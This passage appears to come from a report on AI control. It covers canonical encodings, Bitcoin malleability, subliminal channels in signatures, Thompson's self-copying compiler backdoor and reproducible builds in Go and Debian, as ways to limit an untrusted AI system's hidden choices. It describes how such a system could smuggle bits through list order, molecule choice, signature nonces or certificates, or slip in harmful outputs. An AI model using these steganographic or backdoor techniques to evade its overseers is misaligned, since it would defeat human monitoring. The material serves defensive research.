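An untrusted model still chooses which molecule to propose. Özcelik and Grisoni cite an estimate of more than 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, so if any of them would do, one proposal could carry about 200 bits. Real requests are much narrower but may still have many acceptable answers. If someone asked for 100 new fragments and would accept any of the 9.4 million from Ho and colleagues' run, the order of the list could carry 525 bits and the selection about 1,800 more. Sorting the list by InChI removes the 525 bits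 but also any ranking the model gave, so the receiver would have to rank the candidates independently.

The choice also has physical consequences, because chemists may make the molecule and test it on people. A system could propose a molecule that passes every test in the request but does harm in a way nobody thought to test. A receiver could ask for many more candidates than needed, discard those that fail a trusted screening program, and pick a few of the rest at random. The system could then no longer determine which molecule the chemists make, though it could still fill the list with molecules of a particular kind.

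## Canonical encodings of signed data: Bitcoin's transaction malleability

A chemical database that stores one molecule under two names has a duplicate record. In Bitcoin, two names for one payment could lose people money, because strangers could change the name before the payment was confirmed.

Bitcoin has no central bank. Thousands of computers, called nodes, keep copies of a shared ledger and forward new payments to one another. A payment, or transaction, lists the earlier coins it spends and the addresses that receive them. Operators called miners collect transactions into blocks and add them to the ledger, which confirms them. The system depends on three things:

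- A hash function gives each file a short fingerprint. Bitcoin uses SHA-256.
- A digital signature is data that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. In Bitcoin it shows that the owner of the coins agreed to the payment.
- A transaction identifier, or txid, is the hash of the transaction's bytes. Anyone who later spends the coins refers to them by it.

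A signature cannot cover itself, because the signer would have to know it before computing it. In Bitcoin's original design, the transaction ID (txid) covered the signature's bytes, but even a node forwarding a payment could change those bytes to another valid form without any key. The altered transaction spent the same coins and paid the same people, but it had a different txid. This weakness is called transaction malleability.

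### Two ways to rewrite a signature

Bitcoin's original signature scheme is ECDSA (Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), which uses points on a curve. There is a rule for adding two points, and adding a fixed public point G to itself k times gives a point written kG. Computing kG from k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get k back. The points repeat after n additions, where n is a prime number just below 2²⁵⁶, so all the arithmetic below is modulo n. To sign a message with hash h using the private key x, the signer does the following:

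1. Pick a random number k from 1 to n − 1.
2. Compute the point kG and take its horizontal coordinate as r.
3. Compute s = (h + x·r)/k.

The signature is the pair (r, s). A checker uses the public key P = xG to compute (h/s)G + (r/s)P. This equals ((h + x·r)/s)G, which is kG, so the checker accepts if the point's horizontal coordinate is r. If someone replaces s with n − s, the same calculation gives −kG, the mirror image of kG across the horizontal axis. Its horizontal coordinate is the same, so the altered signature also passes.

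The other freedom is in how the numbers are encoded as bytes. A standard called DER (Distinguished Encoding Rules) gives each pair one byte string, but OpenSSL, the library Bitcoin used to check signatures, also accepted strings that broke the standard. The transaction must also state how many bytes of signature follow, and Bitcoin has several instructions for this. *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox* (Decker and Wattenhofer, 2014) gives the example of a 72-byte signature. The usual instruction is the single byte 48 (hexadecimal for 72), but the three bytes 4D 48 00 have the same effect, much as 0072 means the same as 72.

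*Dealing with malleability* (Wuille, 2014) lists nine such sources of variation. They mattered because people created transactions that referred to txids the ledger had not yet confirmed. Bitcoin Core's *segwit benefits* (2016) describes a case in which Alice pays Bob, and Bob immediately uses that money to pay Charlie. If an altered version of Alice's transaction gets into the ledger, Bob's payment refers to a txid that doesn't exist, so Charlie gets nothing unless Bob pays him again. *How to deal with malleability of BitCoin transactions* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) points out a similar weakness in contracts with a deposit, where the refund transaction that returns the deposit if the contract breaks down could become useless.

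### The claim by Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox was for years the largest bitcoin exchange. On 7 February 2014 it stopped customers from withdrawing bitcoins, and three days later it blamed transaction malleability. By the end of the month it had filed for bankruptcy and put its losses at 850,000 bitcoins.

In the alleged fraud, a customer asked Mt. Gox to withdraw bitcoins, caught the resulting transaction as it spread through the network, and sent out an altered copy. If a miner confirmed the copy, the customer received the bitcoins. But Mt. Gox looked only for the original txid, concluded that the withdrawal had failed, and credited the customer's account again. Bitcoin's reference software was not vulnerable, because it calculates balances from the coins spent in confirmed transactions.

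Decker and Wattenhofer could test the claim because they had been recording the network's traffic since January 2013, with connections to about a fifth of the nodes they could reach. Altered copies of a transaction are identical once the signature part is deleted, so they grouped the copies by the remaining bytes. Groups with more than one version involved 302,700 bitcoins in total, but only 1,811 of these dated from before Mt. Gox stopped withdrawals. About 286,000 came on 10 and 11 February 2014, probably from people imitating the attack after reading Mt. Gox's announcement.

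Altered copies accounted for only about 21% of the value that miners confirmed, so Decker and Wattenhofer estimated that attackers could have stolen at most about 386 bitcoins from all services together before the withdrawals stopped. The 21% success rate comes mostly from later imitators, and earlier attackers may have been more skilled. Even if every early attack had succeeded and targeted Mt. Gox, the attacks would explain about 0.2% of the loss. The recordings can't rule out thefts before 2013.

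Nearly all the attacks used the longer length instruction. Among the groups in which miners confirmed one version, 28,595 of 29,139 were of this type, and Decker and Wattenhofer attributed the other 544 to owners signing the same payment more than once. The attackers did not need to replace s with n − s, because they could alter a transaction by writing a length in a redundant form.

### Three fixes

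In 2014, Wuille proposed rejecting every form but one. The proposal had seven rules for seven of the nine sources of malleability, including strict DER, the shortest possible length instruction, and a limit on s. The developers eventually withdrew it as too complicated but kept some of its rules in separate proposals.

Nodes can enforce a rule through relay policy or through consensus. Under relay policy, they refuse to forward a transaction that breaks the rule, but they still accept a block that contains it. Under a consensus rule, they reject the whole block, so miners cannot get around the rule.

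**Strict encoding.** In January 2015, new versions of OpenSSL started rejecting badly encoded signatures that older versions accepted, and some nodes rejected the ledger that others were following. *Strict DER signatures* (Wuille, 2015) proposed a consensus rule that did not depend on OpenSSL's behaviour, and the network adopted it. A short function enforces the rule with 14 tests, such as whether the stated lengths add up and whether a number begins with an unnecessary zero. The rule did not harm honest users, because anyone can convert a badly encoded signature into the strict form.

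The low-s rule accepts only the smaller of s and n − s, which always differ because n is odd. If n were 31, for example, the rule would accept 10 and reject 21. In October 2015, gmaxwell (2015) made this a relay policy in the reference software in *Test LowS in standardness, removes nuisance malleability vector*. Lau and Wuille (2016) proposed making it a consensus rule in *Dealing with signature encoding malleability*, but the network never did. A miner who changes the standard software can therefore still replace s with n − s in an old-style transaction.

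**Signatures outside the identifier.** The third fix, segregated witness, took effect in August 2017. In *Segregated Witness (Consensus layer)*, Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille (2015) argued that signatures are needed to check a payment but do not affect what it does. Their design moves signatures to a separate part of the transaction and leaves them out of the txid. A second identifier, the wtxid, covers the whole transaction, including the signatures. Changing a signature now changes only the wtxid, which may slow block relay a little.

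Segregated witness has two advantages over canonical signatures. It covers ways of rewriting a signature that nobody has thought of yet, and it limits what key holders can do. If a payment needs signatures from two of three owners, a canonical encoding would still let any one of the signers change the txid by making a new signature. With segregated witness, changing the txid takes the agreement of two owners.

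The new txid also made some contracts possible for the first time. Suppose Alice and Bob want to put money into an account that needs both their signatures for withdrawals. Each wants a signed refund before paying in, so that the other can't block access to the money. The refund has to identify the payment into the account by its txid. Under the old rules, they couldn't compute that txid until both had signed the payment, and then either of them could publish it and refuse to sign the refund. Now they can sign the refund before the payment. The Lightning Network, a system for fast payments outside the main ledger, relies on this.

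The fix protects a transaction only if all the coins it spends are of the new type. It keeps the signatures in the ledger, so anyone can still read them.

### Messages hidden in the signer's random number

All of these changes are meant to stop third parties from altering a signature. The signer has far more freedom, because the signer chooses k. The values k and n − k give the same r and opposite values of s, so the low-s rule merges them into one signature. That still leaves about 2²⁵⁵ acceptable signatures for each message, half as many as without the rule.

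The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons studied this freedom in connection with arms control. According to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union had decided to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The country that owned a sensor needed its readings signed so that the host could not falsify them, and the host needed to be sure that the signatures carried no hidden information. A sensor meant to report only whether a silo held a missile could have revealed the silo's location, which would help in planning a first strike.

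Simmons introduced the term "subliminal channel" for such a hidden path in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) begins with a one-bit example. Two secret keys encrypt a message differently, but one public key decrypts both results to the same text. The host decrypts the message and finds the promised text, while the intended reader also learns the hidden bit by checking which key the sender used.

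Signature schemes leave room for much more. There are two basic methods:

- The signer uses the hidden message itself as k. A reader who knows the private key x can solve the signing formula for k = (h + x·r)/s. Simmons demonstrated this for a scheme by Taher ElGamal that is related to ECDSA. The message can be as long as k, but the reader then also has the power to forge signatures.
- The signer tries random values of k until the last few bits of r spell the message. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts, and each further bit doubles the work. The reader doesn't need the private key.

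Someone who has only the public key sees a normal signature in either case. Anderson and colleagues also found a way to send long messages in ElGamal's scheme without revealing the whole private key, and showed that the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm prevents this by working in a group whose size is a prime number. The points on Bitcoin's curve also form such a group, but the two basic methods still work there.

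### Deterministic and unique signatures

*Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), published as the internet specification RFC 6979, gives a rule for computing k. The signer computes k by applying a keyed hash function several times to the private key and the hash of the message, and tries again if the result is out of range. The rule was meant to protect honest signers, since even a slight bias in k can let an attacker work out the private key, and devices like smartcards often lack a good source of randomness.

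Outsiders can't enforce such a rule, since confirming that the signer followed it requires recomputing k, which takes the private key. Comparing two signatures of the same message doesn't help much either, because a dishonest device could use a different rule that is just as repeatable.

Some signature schemes solve the problem by having only one valid signature for each message and key:

| Scheme | Valid signatures per message | Can an outsider tell that the signer had no choice? |
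|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with random k and low s | about 2²⁵⁵ | No |
| ECDSA with k from RFC 6979 | about 2²⁵⁵ | No |
| Ed25519, which derives k from the key and message by design | about 2²⁵² | No |
| RSA with the older PKCS #1 padding | 1, if the key is properly made | Yes |
| BLS, which Ethereum's validators use | 1 | Yes |

With a unique signature scheme, verifying a signature also confirms that it is canonical. The signer can still choose the key and whether to sign.

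A receiver who has to use ECDSA can take part in choosing k instead. Some hardware wallets, which are small devices that sign Bitcoin payments, work this way. The device first commits to a point kG, the computer then sends a random number t, and the device must sign with k plus a hash of kG and t. The computer can check r against the resulting point without learning k. There are still 2²⁵⁵ possible signatures, but the device can't steer the choice to encode a message except by aborting, which conveys very little information.

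### Canonical formats for data

Signed data other than payments has the same encoding problem. JSON, the text format that most web services use to exchange data, allows extra spaces, any order of fields and several ways to write a number. RFC 8785 (2020) defines a canonical form for JSON. To produce it, a program removes the extra spaces, sorts the fields by name, and writes numbers and special characters in one fixed way. For example, `{"to": "Bob", "amount": 1e2}` and `{"amount":100.0,"to":"Bob"}` both become `{"amount":100,"to":"Bob"}`.

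RFC 8785 treats numbers as most JavaScript programs do, with about 16 digits of precision, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 and two different amounts have the same canonical form. Large numbers therefore have to be sent as text. RFC 8785 can also give different canonical forms to text that looks the same on a screen, because the letter é can be one character or an e followed by an accent, and it keeps these distinct.

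CBOR, the binary format mentioned earlier, has five ways to write the number 10, taking one, two, three, five or nine bytes. Attackers used the same redundancy in Bitcoin's length instructions. The deterministic encoding in RFC 8949 (2020) requires the shortest form and sorts the keys of each record by their bytes. An earlier specification from 2013 sorted shorter keys first. The two rules put the keys 100 and −1 in opposite orders, so anyone who compares hashes has to say which rule applies.

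When several programs read the same signed data, rejecting anything non-canonical is safer than converting it to canonical form. Suppose a record contains the field "amount" twice, once with 1 and once with 100. The program that checks the signature might use the first value, while the program that makes the payment uses the last. RFC 8785 forbids such duplicates, but this protects only receivers whose software checks for them.

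### Certificates from an untrusted AI system

When a receiver wants to leave an AI system as little choice as possible in how it writes the certificate for an answer, a rule only helps if the checker can tell when the system breaks it. A checker can enforce a rule to use the shortest encoding, as with strict DER. Enforcing a rule that the system derive its random choices from the question requires the receiver to rerun the whole computation, as people do when they compare hashes of software builds.

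It is better to ask for a certificate with only one valid form, where one exists. To show that 1,001 is not prime, a system could name any of the factors 7, 11, 13, 77, 91 and 143, which gives it more than two bits of choice. If the receiver asks for all the prime factors in ascending order, the only correct answer is 7, 11, 13. The checker has to confirm that the three numbers are prime, are in order and multiply to 1,001. For larger numbers, finding all the prime factors can take the system far more work than showing that the number isn't prime.

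Most certificates have no canonical form, but the receiver can leave them out of the answer's identifier, as segregated witness does with signatures in Bitcoin's transaction IDs. A theorem's identifier could be the hash of its formal statement, and a graph's could be the hash of its canonical form, with the proof or original file stored separately. If the receiver recognized answers only by their file hashes, a system could change one byte of a rejected answer and resubmit it, and the receiver would treat it as new.

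## Deterministic compilation: the Go toolchain

Comparing hashes of software builds works only if everyone who repeats a build gets the same bytes, and most builds need a lot of work to make that happen. Go, an open-source programming language from Google, is a well-documented case in which the developers did this work. Since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, anyone can rebuild the programs that translate Go code and compare the results with the files Google distributes. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) describes how the team Cox led achieved this.

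### Why one program has many correct binaries

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A processor runs machine code, a series of numeric instructions stored in a file called a binary. A compiler translates source code into machine code, usually in pieces, and a linker joins the pieces and assigns them memory addresses. Go's toolchain consists of its compiler, linker and related programs.

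The source code determines what a program does, but many different binaries can do the same thing. To double a number, the compiler can multiply it by two, add it to itself or shift its bits by one place. A processor has only a few registers, or fast storage slots, so the compiler has to choose which variables to keep in them. The linker can put ten functions in any of about 3.6 million orders. As with many kinds of formula, no canonicalizer can remove all of this variation. Go's developers had the more modest goal of making each version of the source code always compile to the same binary, whichever computer compiles it.

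The Go team wanted reproducible builds for security. Few people can read a binary, so the least visible way to attack an open-source program is to replace the binary that users download and leave the source code unchanged. If outsiders can rebuild the original binary from source, they can detect the replacement without understanding it.

### Relevant inputs

Cox calls a piece of information a relevant input if changing it can change a build's output. Some relevant inputs are unintended. For example, archive files record when each file inside them was last changed, so two builds a minute apart can produce different archives from the same source code.

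A developer can either document a relevant input, so that others can recreate it, or eliminate it. Documentation is enough for a reproducible build, but people may not bother to repeat the build if they first have to match the original operating system, compiler and user name. *Reproducing Go binaries byte-by-byte*, a guide to earlier Go builds, lists the same compiler version and the same directories among the requirements. The directories had to match because the binary contained many file paths.

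Cox calls a build perfectly reproducible if its source code is the only relevant input. Only programs that build themselves can meet this standard, since the output of any other build also depends on the compiler version. Fixing that version and using two build settings is enough to make the build of an ordinary Go program without C code reproducible.

The versions of the libraries a program uses are also inputs to a build. *Reproducible, Verifiable, Verified Builds* (2018) compares Go with Rust, whose package manager picks the newest acceptable version of a library unless a separate file fixes the choice. Go picks the lowest version that satisfies every stated requirement, so a new release of a library doesn't change the result.

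### The three-stage bootstrap

The Go toolchain is itself a Go program, so building it takes an older copy of Go. The build has three stages:

1. An older release compiles the new source code, which produces toolchain1.
2. Toolchain1 compiles the same source code again, which produces toolchain2.
3. Toolchain2 compiles it once more, which produces toolchain3.

Toolchain1 and toolchain2 contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But both come from the same new source code, so they should give the same output for the same input. When each compiles that source code, the results, toolchain2 and toolchain3, should therefore be identical bit for bit. If they aren't, either a compiler has a bug or something other than the source code is affecting the result.

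Go 1.10 depended on this match. It introduced a cache that reuses earlier results when a fingerprint of all the inputs is unchanged, and the toolchain is one of those inputs. To make the stages match, the developers first had to remove two sources of randomness:

- **Maps.** A map stores values under names, like a dictionary, and Go visits its entries in random order so that programmers don't come to rely on any particular order. A compiler that goes through a map and writes out what it finds can give a different binary on every run.
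- **Parallel work.** The compiler translates several functions at once, and the order in which they finish depends on timing.

In both cases, the developers had to find each place where the order reached the output and sort the list before using it.

### Sorting and ties

Sorting may not determine a single order, because a sorting routine can put equal items in any order. For example, if a linker receives variables b, c and d in that order and sorts them by size, and b and c take four bytes each while d takes one, b and c can end up in either order.

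- Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among those already sorted. It returns d, b, c.
- Selection sort finds the smallest item and swaps it with the first. Here d trades places with b, so the result is d, c, b.

Both results are correct, and the program works equally well with either. The order of 20 variables of the same size could carry 61 bits, just like the order of the list of 20 acquaintances.

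The Go linker sorts data by size, and the part of the compiler that assigns registers may sort variables by how often the program uses them. During the bootstrap, toolchain1 used the sorting package from the older release, while toolchain2 used the new one. If the two packages ordered equal items differently, the two toolchains did too, and toolchain2 no longer matched toolchain3. This affected Go 1.21, because its build starts from Go 1.17 and Go's developers had switched to a faster sorting method in between.

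One solution is to use a comparison rule that never treats two different items as equal, for example one that orders variables of the same size by name. The sorted list is then a canonical form, since it doesn't depend on the sorting method or the items' original order. But the toolchain sorts lists in many places, and enforcing this rule everywhere was too much work.

The developers instead copied the new release's sorting package into the source code that the older release compiles, so that every stage breaks ties in the same way. In the commit message, Cox wrote that the compiler depended on how two packages broke ties and that he was bundling both "instead of trying to find them all". Copying the code makes the sorting deterministic but not canonical, because the result still depends on the order of the input. A list read from a map in random order therefore still needs a comparison rule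 that leaves no ties.

Compression involves a similar choice, since many different compressed files unpack to the same data. The linker compresses debugging information, so the developers copied the compression package as well. By January 2026 the list of copied packages in Go's source code also included packages for reading several binary formats.

### Traces of the machine that ran the build

The stages can match on one computer while two computers still give different results. The largest remaining problem was Go's use of C. On most systems, Go's network package included C code, which was compiled by whatever C compiler the building machine had, so the output could vary between machines. The binaries also contained the location of the dynamic linker, the program that loads shared libraries when another program starts. That location differs between Linux distributions, so a toolchain built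 on Alpine Linux differed from one built on Ubuntu and didn't run on Ubuntu.

The Go developers stopped shipping the compiled network package in Go 1.20 and built the whole toolchain without C in Go 1.21. On macOS they first had to rewrite the network package to call Apple's system libraries directly. Building without C also let the standard toolchain run unmodified on Alpine for the first time.

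The other inputs were smaller:

| Relevant input | How it reached the files | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source directory | Binaries contained full paths such as /home/user/go/src/cmd/compile/main.go | Keep only the part that is the same everywhere, cmd/compile/main.go |
| Operating system | A bug let Windows backslashes into some paths | Use forward slashes everywhere |
| Processor | On ARM systems, the build checked whether the machine had floating-point hardware | Assume that it does, unless the build runs on an ARM machine without it |
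| Packaging programs | They were in a separate repository and changed over time | Move them into the main source code |
| User and group IDs | Archives recorded the account that ran the build | Clear them |
| Clock | Archives recorded when the build wrote each file | Use a time stored in the source code with the version number |

Go's build program also sets the language of the system to a fixed value and clears several settings that a user might have changed.

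### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

A matching rebuild is weak evidence if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix and later one of Go's designers, constructed this attack in three steps in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

The first step is a program that prints its own source code. It stores its text as data and prints that text twice, once as code and once as data.

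Second, a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The programmer can then replace 11 with \v in the source code, because the existing binary already translates \v to 11. The number is now only in the binary, and each new compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

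The third step combines the first two. Thompson changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. He also made it recognize its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler binary. After compiling this version once, he restored the original source code. From then on, the binary reinserted the backdoor whenever someone used it to rebuild the compiler, and nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code.

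In 2023 Cox asked Thompson for the code of his compiler backdoor and ran it. According to *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), the code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918. When the backdoored compiler compiled the clean source code, the result was again 12,918 bytes. Cox wrote a version for Go, which also survived a rebuild from clean source code.

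Thompson once tricked another group at Bell Labs into installing his backdoored compiler. Cox, who heard the story from Thompson, reports that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself, though some accounts say they never detected the attack. A bug in the backdoor was adding a byte each time. When someone investigated by compiling to assembly language, a readable form of machine code, the backdoor disappeared because it did not copy itself into that output. Thompson says the group never found out what it was. They noticed a problem because the bug made the build unreproducible, but a backdoor without the bug would have passed that test.

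The three-stage test can also fail to detect a corrupted older release. That release can corrupt toolchain1, which then corrupts toolchain2 and toolchain3 in the same way, so the last two still match. Dong, in *Reproducible builds, binaries and trust*, calls such a system "reproducibly malicious". He also describes a simpler attack from 2015, when someone posted altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, on a Chinese file-sharing site. Developers who used them unknowingly put malicious code into some of the country's most popular apps.

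### Diverse double-compiling

The defence is to bring in a second compiler as a check on the first. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he first presented in 2005, worked it out. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code and T a different compiler. The checker does the following:

1. Compile S with A and confirm that the result is A. This is a control, and a corrupted compiler can pass it.
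2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A bit for bit.

B will normally contain different machine code from A, and it may run on a different type of processor. But if S really is the source code of A, B behaves as A should. A compiles S to an exact copy of itself, so B should also produce A when it compiles S. The suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert a backdoor into C. If A has a hidden backdoor, C will therefore differ from A.

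The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- T, the computers used and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would affect the result. T may be malicious in other ways.
- T handles every feature of the language that S uses, and in the way that S expects.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic. T does not have to be.
- Every option, library or other input that affects the output is the same as in the original build.

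The first assumption is the most important. An attacker would have to corrupt both A and every compiler that anyone uses as T, and the defender can choose T after the attack. T can be slow and old, since it only has to compile one program, and a compiler written long before A is unlikely to contain code that recognizes A. If the other assumptions fail, the usual result is a mismatch with an innocent cause, which takes the checker time to investigate but does not hide an attack.

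Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends the method to compilers that were built by a different compiler, and gives a formal proof. He demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he deliberately corrupted.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, which may be malicious. An attacker could add a self-copying backdoor to the source code of one release and remove it from the next. Anyone who reviewed only the later source code would miss the backdoor, which could remain in the binary. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the check for every release, or at least regularly.

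Go's ordinary build follows the same steps, with the older release as T, toolchain1 as B and toolchain2 as C. But an older Go release is a weak choice of T because it shares its ancestry with the compiler under test. Cox argues that Go is safe from a backdoor that exists only in binaries, because each release can be built from an earlier one, all the way back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. However, a corrupted C compiler could in principle plant a backdoor in Go 1.4 that recognizes later versions.

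### What independent rebuilds have found

Before each release, the Go team builds every distribution on both a Linux and a Windows system, and the results must be identical. The team also publishes gorebuild, a program that rebuilds current versions from source and compares them with the downloads. In the report for 19 January (Go, 2026), release candidate 1.26rc2 passed in a run that took two hours and four minutes.

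These checks don't help anyone who suspects Google itself. Andrew Ayer, a developer outside Google with experience of Debian's reproducible builds, therefore runs his own. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), he reports that his program, Source Spotter, had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since Go 1.21.0, for every operating system and processor. Outside checks matter more for Go than for many languages because the go command can download and run a newer toolchain automatically. Google records each toolchain's hash in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, and Source Spotter also checks that the log shows everyone the same entries.

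To check for a backdoor in the C compiler, Ayer built Go 1.4.3 with GCC and Clang, on Debian and Amazon Linux. From each starting point he built Go 1.17.13 and then Go 1.20.14, and he got the same bytes every time. He therefore considers a compiler backdoor "vanishingly unlikely". The evidence is strong, but it would be weaker if one of the C compilers had been used to build the other, since both could then carry the same backdoor.

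He met three odd cases:

- Google signs the macOS toolchains with a secret key, so Source Spotter has to remove the signatures before comparing.
- The 32-bit ARM toolchains match only if the build targets version 6 of that processor family. The exception is Go 1.21.0, which Google accidentally built for version 7.
- The log contains a toolchain for Go 1.9.2rc2, which is not a valid version number. Somebody released it by mistake, and nobody can delete it from the log.

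Google could also send Ayer source code with a backdoor and send everyone else a clean copy. His rebuild would then match a malicious binary. He publishes the hash of every source archive he builds so that others can detect this by comparing it with the hashes of their own copies.

Cox tested the Go 1.21.0 package in Ubuntu. On a Mac, without any Ubuntu software, he matched two of Ubuntu's packaging choices and reproduced every binary that his build and Ubuntu's package had in common. The remaining differences were harmless, such as missing documentation, a new timestamp inside an image and altered first lines in eight scripts. Rebuilding the package with Ubuntu's own tools would have been a weaker test, because corrupted tools could have inserted the same malicious code both times.

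### Why it worked for Go

The effort lasted more than five years, from Go 1.10 to Go 1.21, though most of it went into the last two releases. The developers had to trace each difference separately to the code that caused it and change that code. They could do this because the toolchain's source code was public and they controlled it. An outsider with a closed compiler could run it twice and notice a difference, but could rarely find the cause and could not remove it. The macOS and Windows installers are made with other people's tools, and checkers would need the same versions of those tools to rebuild them, so gorebuild compares the files inside the installers instead.

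A receiver can use such a toolchain to limit what an untrusted AI system decides about a program. If the system sends a finished binary, it can choose the order of the functions, the registers and everything else the compiler would normally determine. If it sends source code, and the receiver compiles that code with a toolchain and settings chosen in advance, the system chooses only what is in the source code, including names and the order of statements. The receiver still has to review the source code, since the compiler will preserve any backdoor in it.

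## Reproducible builds across a whole distribution: Debian and others

The Go team had to make one family of programs reproducible and controlled all the source code, whereas a Linux distribution faces the same task with tens of thousands of programs by unrelated authors. Linux is only the core of an operating system. Distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Arch Linux collect the source code of everything else, from text editors to web servers, compile it, and publish the results as packages that users can install with a single command.

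Users rely on a distribution to choose honest source code and to compile it faithfully. Reproducible builds help only with the compiling. Without them, even the people who compiled a package cannot be sure that it matches its source code.

### How a rebuild check works

In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026), who has worked on Debian's reproducible builds since 2014, describes how the distribution's rebuild service checks a package:

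1. When one of Debian's own machines compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file. According to Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition*, this file lists the source code, the resulting packages and the exact version of every package used in the build, and the builder signs it.
2. A rebuilder, which is a separate computer that watches for new packages, reads the file and downloads the listed versions. Debian archives every update to its repositories, so old versions remain available.
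3. The rebuilder sets up a minimal system with those versions, isolated from the rest of the computer, and compiles the source code.
4. It compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. If the two are identical bit for bit, which a comparison of hashes can show, the rebuilder has reproduced the package.

The .buildinfo file documents the compiler and libraries, which are relevant inputs to the build. It records only what one builder claims to have done, so it is not proof by itself.

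Timestamps need a different fix, because nobody can repeat a build at the same moment. Levsen's list of common reasons for differences includes "timestamps" six times before build paths. The standard remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read). It holds the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so 1700000000 means 14 November 2023 at 22:13:20 UTC. A build tool that would otherwise write the current time into a file writes this value instead, and an archiving tool lowers any later file date to it. Debian takes the value from the latest entry in the package's changelog, which is part of the source code, so every builder gets the same date.

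Any fixed date would make the builds match. Debian takes the date from the changelog, whose author can encode almost 25 bits of information by choosing a time to the second within a given year. A receiver who distrusts the author can set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a date of their own.

Debian also runs a stress test, which varies the build conditions to find anything that might affect the output. The rebuild service, started in 2024, instead repeats the original conditions as closely as it can. Some Debian developers call this the easy version of the test, but Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, argues that it tests what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

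### Debian's rule of May 2026

The idea is more than 30 years old, but few projects used it before the 2010s. Bitcoin's developers adopted it early, and several of them built each release and signed the resulting hash. Debian's developers first met about it at their 2013 conference, designed the .buildinfo file in 2014 and began automated tests in 2015. In 2017 they adopted a non-binding policy that packages should build reproducibly. By May 2026 they and others had fixed 4,347 bugs related to reproducibility, mostly in the original programs and not just in Debian's copies.

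New versions of Debian packages first enter a branch named unstable. If they pass certain checks, a program moves them to testing, the branch that becomes the next release. On 9 May 2026 the release team added reproducibility to those checks, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. The program now blocks a new package if the rebuild service cannot reproduce it, and blocks an update if the service could reproduce the package before the update but not after it.

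The rule has several exceptions:

- Packages that were already in testing and have never been reproducible can stay there for now.
- A maintainer who cannot fix a package can ask the release team for an exemption and explain the reason.
- The release team can exempt whole categories, such as the small packages that Debian's installer uses, and can ignore results for particular types of processor.

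heise's *Debian 14*, a news report, has a headline saying that reproducible builds "become mandatory", which is so far true only of new packages and of those that had already passed. Levsen expects a binding policy for all packages in 2027. He considers reaching 100% a political decision and not a technical problem.

He also gave the rebuild service's figures for May 2026. Trixie is Debian 13, the current release, and forky is the future Debian 14:

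| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, packages that run on any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Forky, amd64 (most PCs) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky, arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| Forky, ppc64el | 91.1% | 531 |
| Forky, riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |
| Trixie, packages that run on any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Trixie, amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie security updates, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

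The low figures for forky on ppc64el and riscv64 probably reflect packages that the service had not yet rebuilt, since ppc64el has about as many failures as amd64 and riscv64 has fewer. The figure for security updates is more concerning because users rightly install these quickly, although it is based on fewer than 100 packages. Forky for amd64 scored 95.4% on the stress test in June, according to Reproducible Builds.

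For an individual user, the share of packages that are reproducible matters less than whether any installed package is unverified, because one backdoored package would be enough to compromise the machine. Levsen ran a tool that checks the packages on a computer against the service's results, and 60 of 2,268 were not reproducible.

### Old packages and missing ingredients

Nix is a package manager that identifies each package by a hash of its build recipe, which specifies the complete software environment for the build. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of Nix's collection between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% of the packages still compiled. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% were identical bit for bit to the original builds, and the share tended to rise over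 time. Build dates written into the files explained about 15% of the mismatches.

The upward trend may be because newer packages are better made or because older ones became harder to reproduce as they aged. Malka and colleagues could not separate these effects because they had no record of which packages were reproducible when they were new.

F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself, does have such records. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously reproduced, published between September 2018 and February 2026. F-Droid had not recorded which system it used for each build, so they inferred the Debian version from the publication date and recreated it.

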